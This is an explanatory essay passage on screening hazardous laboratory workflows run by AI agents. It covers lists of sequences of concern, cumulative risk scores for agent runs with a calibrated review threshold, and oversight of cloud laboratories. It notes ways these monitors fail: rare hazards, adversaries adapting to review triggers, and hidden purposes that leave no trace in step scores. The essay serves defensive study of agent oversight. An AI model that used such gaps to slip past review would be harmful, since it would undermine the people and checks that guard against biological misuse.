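### Dangers that nobody has listed

"Never combine dangerous items" has a short formula in first-order LTL:

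∀x ∀y G(dangerous(x, y) → ¬(held(x) ∧ held(y)))

The difficulty is deciding which pairs are dangerous. A laboratory with 200 items has 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 groups of three. Experts have studied only some of these combinations, and a more expressive logic would not identify the dangerous ones among the rest.

Lists of single items have similar problems. EBRC explains that lists of regulated organisms cover many harmless DNA sequences and omit some harmful ones. New research also changes what counts as a concern, so a list becomes outdated unless somebody pays to maintain it.

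Developers of screening tools also disagree about what to do when there is little evidence about whether a sequence is hazardous. EBRC reports that some treat a sequence from a regulated organism as harmless until it is shown to be hazardous, while others treat it as hazardous until it is shown to be harmless. The first approach misses more hazards, and the second stops more legitimate work. According to NTI, NIST will maintain the list and the algorithm for deciding which sequences are of concern under the new US policy. That should make suppliers more consistent, but it does not make the list complete.

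If experts discover a dangerous combination and add it to the list, a supplier can check its stored orders against the new rule and find customers who already have both items. The supplier can then ask those customers about their purchases, although it cannot undo the sales.

The laboratory can block every unfamiliar combination that an expert has not approved. This is safe in the same way as treating every unreviewed tool call as an order. It suits a laboratory that repeats a few routine procedures, but would severely hinder one whose purpose is to try new combinations.

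### Risk as a matter of degree

A temporal rule either permits a trace or forbids it, but experts often disagree about how dangerous something is, or think of danger as a scale. EBRC asked 40 workshop participants to rate features that might affect how much concern a sequence deserves, from 1 for unimportant to 5 for essential. The scale of the possible harm averaged 4.4, the type of harm 4.3, and the prospects for mitigating it 3.3. A single label such as "of concern" doesn't record any of these features separately, or how much experts disagree about the danger.

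A laboratory could set a threshold for each step, but then many steps with small risks would pass even if their combined risk was large. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, score an agent's whole run instead. Each step j gets a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the scores combine into

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T)

With 50 steps that each score 0.02, S is about 0.64, so the run can trigger a review although no step looks alarming.

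The system accepts a run if S is at most some threshold, and otherwise intervenes, for example by calling a person. To choose the threshold, developers take n past runs that people or programs have already checked for failures. They use the highest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of failed runs it would have accepted) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk they are willing to tolerate. Opoku and Banahene show that the probability of accepting a failed run is then at most α, apart from a small error that comes from testing only a limited set of thresholds. This is an average over runs, so it does not guarantee that any particular run is safe. It also requires future runs to resemble the past ones.

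The guarantee is useful for common failures like the ones the paper tests, such as an agent retrieving the wrong document. It is of little use for very rare ones. If ten workflows in a million are hazardous and α is 1%, a system that accepts everything already has a failure rate 1,000 times lower than the target. To reduce the rate to one in a million, the developers would have to set α to one in a million. The left side of the formula is never less than 1/(n + 1), so they would need at least 999,999 checked runs, and the threshold could not have accepted any failures among them.

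People who intend harm may also change their methods when they learn what triggers a review, so that future runs no longer resemble past ones.

Risk scores do not solve the problem of hidden purpose either. Opoku and Banahene divide accepted failures into those that are visible in the final answer and those that happened earlier and left no sign in it. In their notation, A is 1 if the system accepts the run, V is 1 if the final answer visibly fails, U is 1 if an earlier step failed, and R is 1 if either failure occurred:

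E[AR] = E[AV] + E[A(1 − V)U]

Controlling the first term on the right does not control the second, so they score every step instead of only the answer. But a score that depends only on the steps will be the same for two projects with identical steps. A more realistic use of scores is to rank the 10,010 stopped projects so that reviewers start with the ones whose steps carry the most risk.

### The case of cloud laboratories

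*Cloud laboratories* are automated laboratories that customers control remotely through software. They seem to combine several of these problems, because a customer could send instructions from anywhere without owning equipment or having laboratory skills. The Frontier Model Forum expects that cloud laboratories and AI agents together could further reduce the expertise needed for advanced biological work.

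There is a good case that the present risk is overstated. Earlier in 2026, only a handful of companies offered cloud laboratories to outside customers, and contracts with one reportedly started above $250,000 a year. Each provider had its own software for describing experiments, and customers usually needed the provider's staff to help get a procedure running. The service suited large numbers of similar experiments better than unusual, one-off work. Even in OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks, engineers made some adjustments by hand.

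If this is right, hazardous workflows in cloud laboratories are rarer than people fear, and a rule that stops 1% of legitimate customers is harder to justify there. Cloud laboratories also avoid some of the monitoring problems, because their machines log what they do and the provider holds the full record of work done on its premises. Staff who help a customer set up an experiment can also ask about its purpose, which no event label would record.

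This reassurance may not last. Agents are getting better at writing instructions for laboratory equipment, so customers will need less help from staff. Providers can already screen requested experiments and verify customers, and those checks will matter more as customers talk to staff less.
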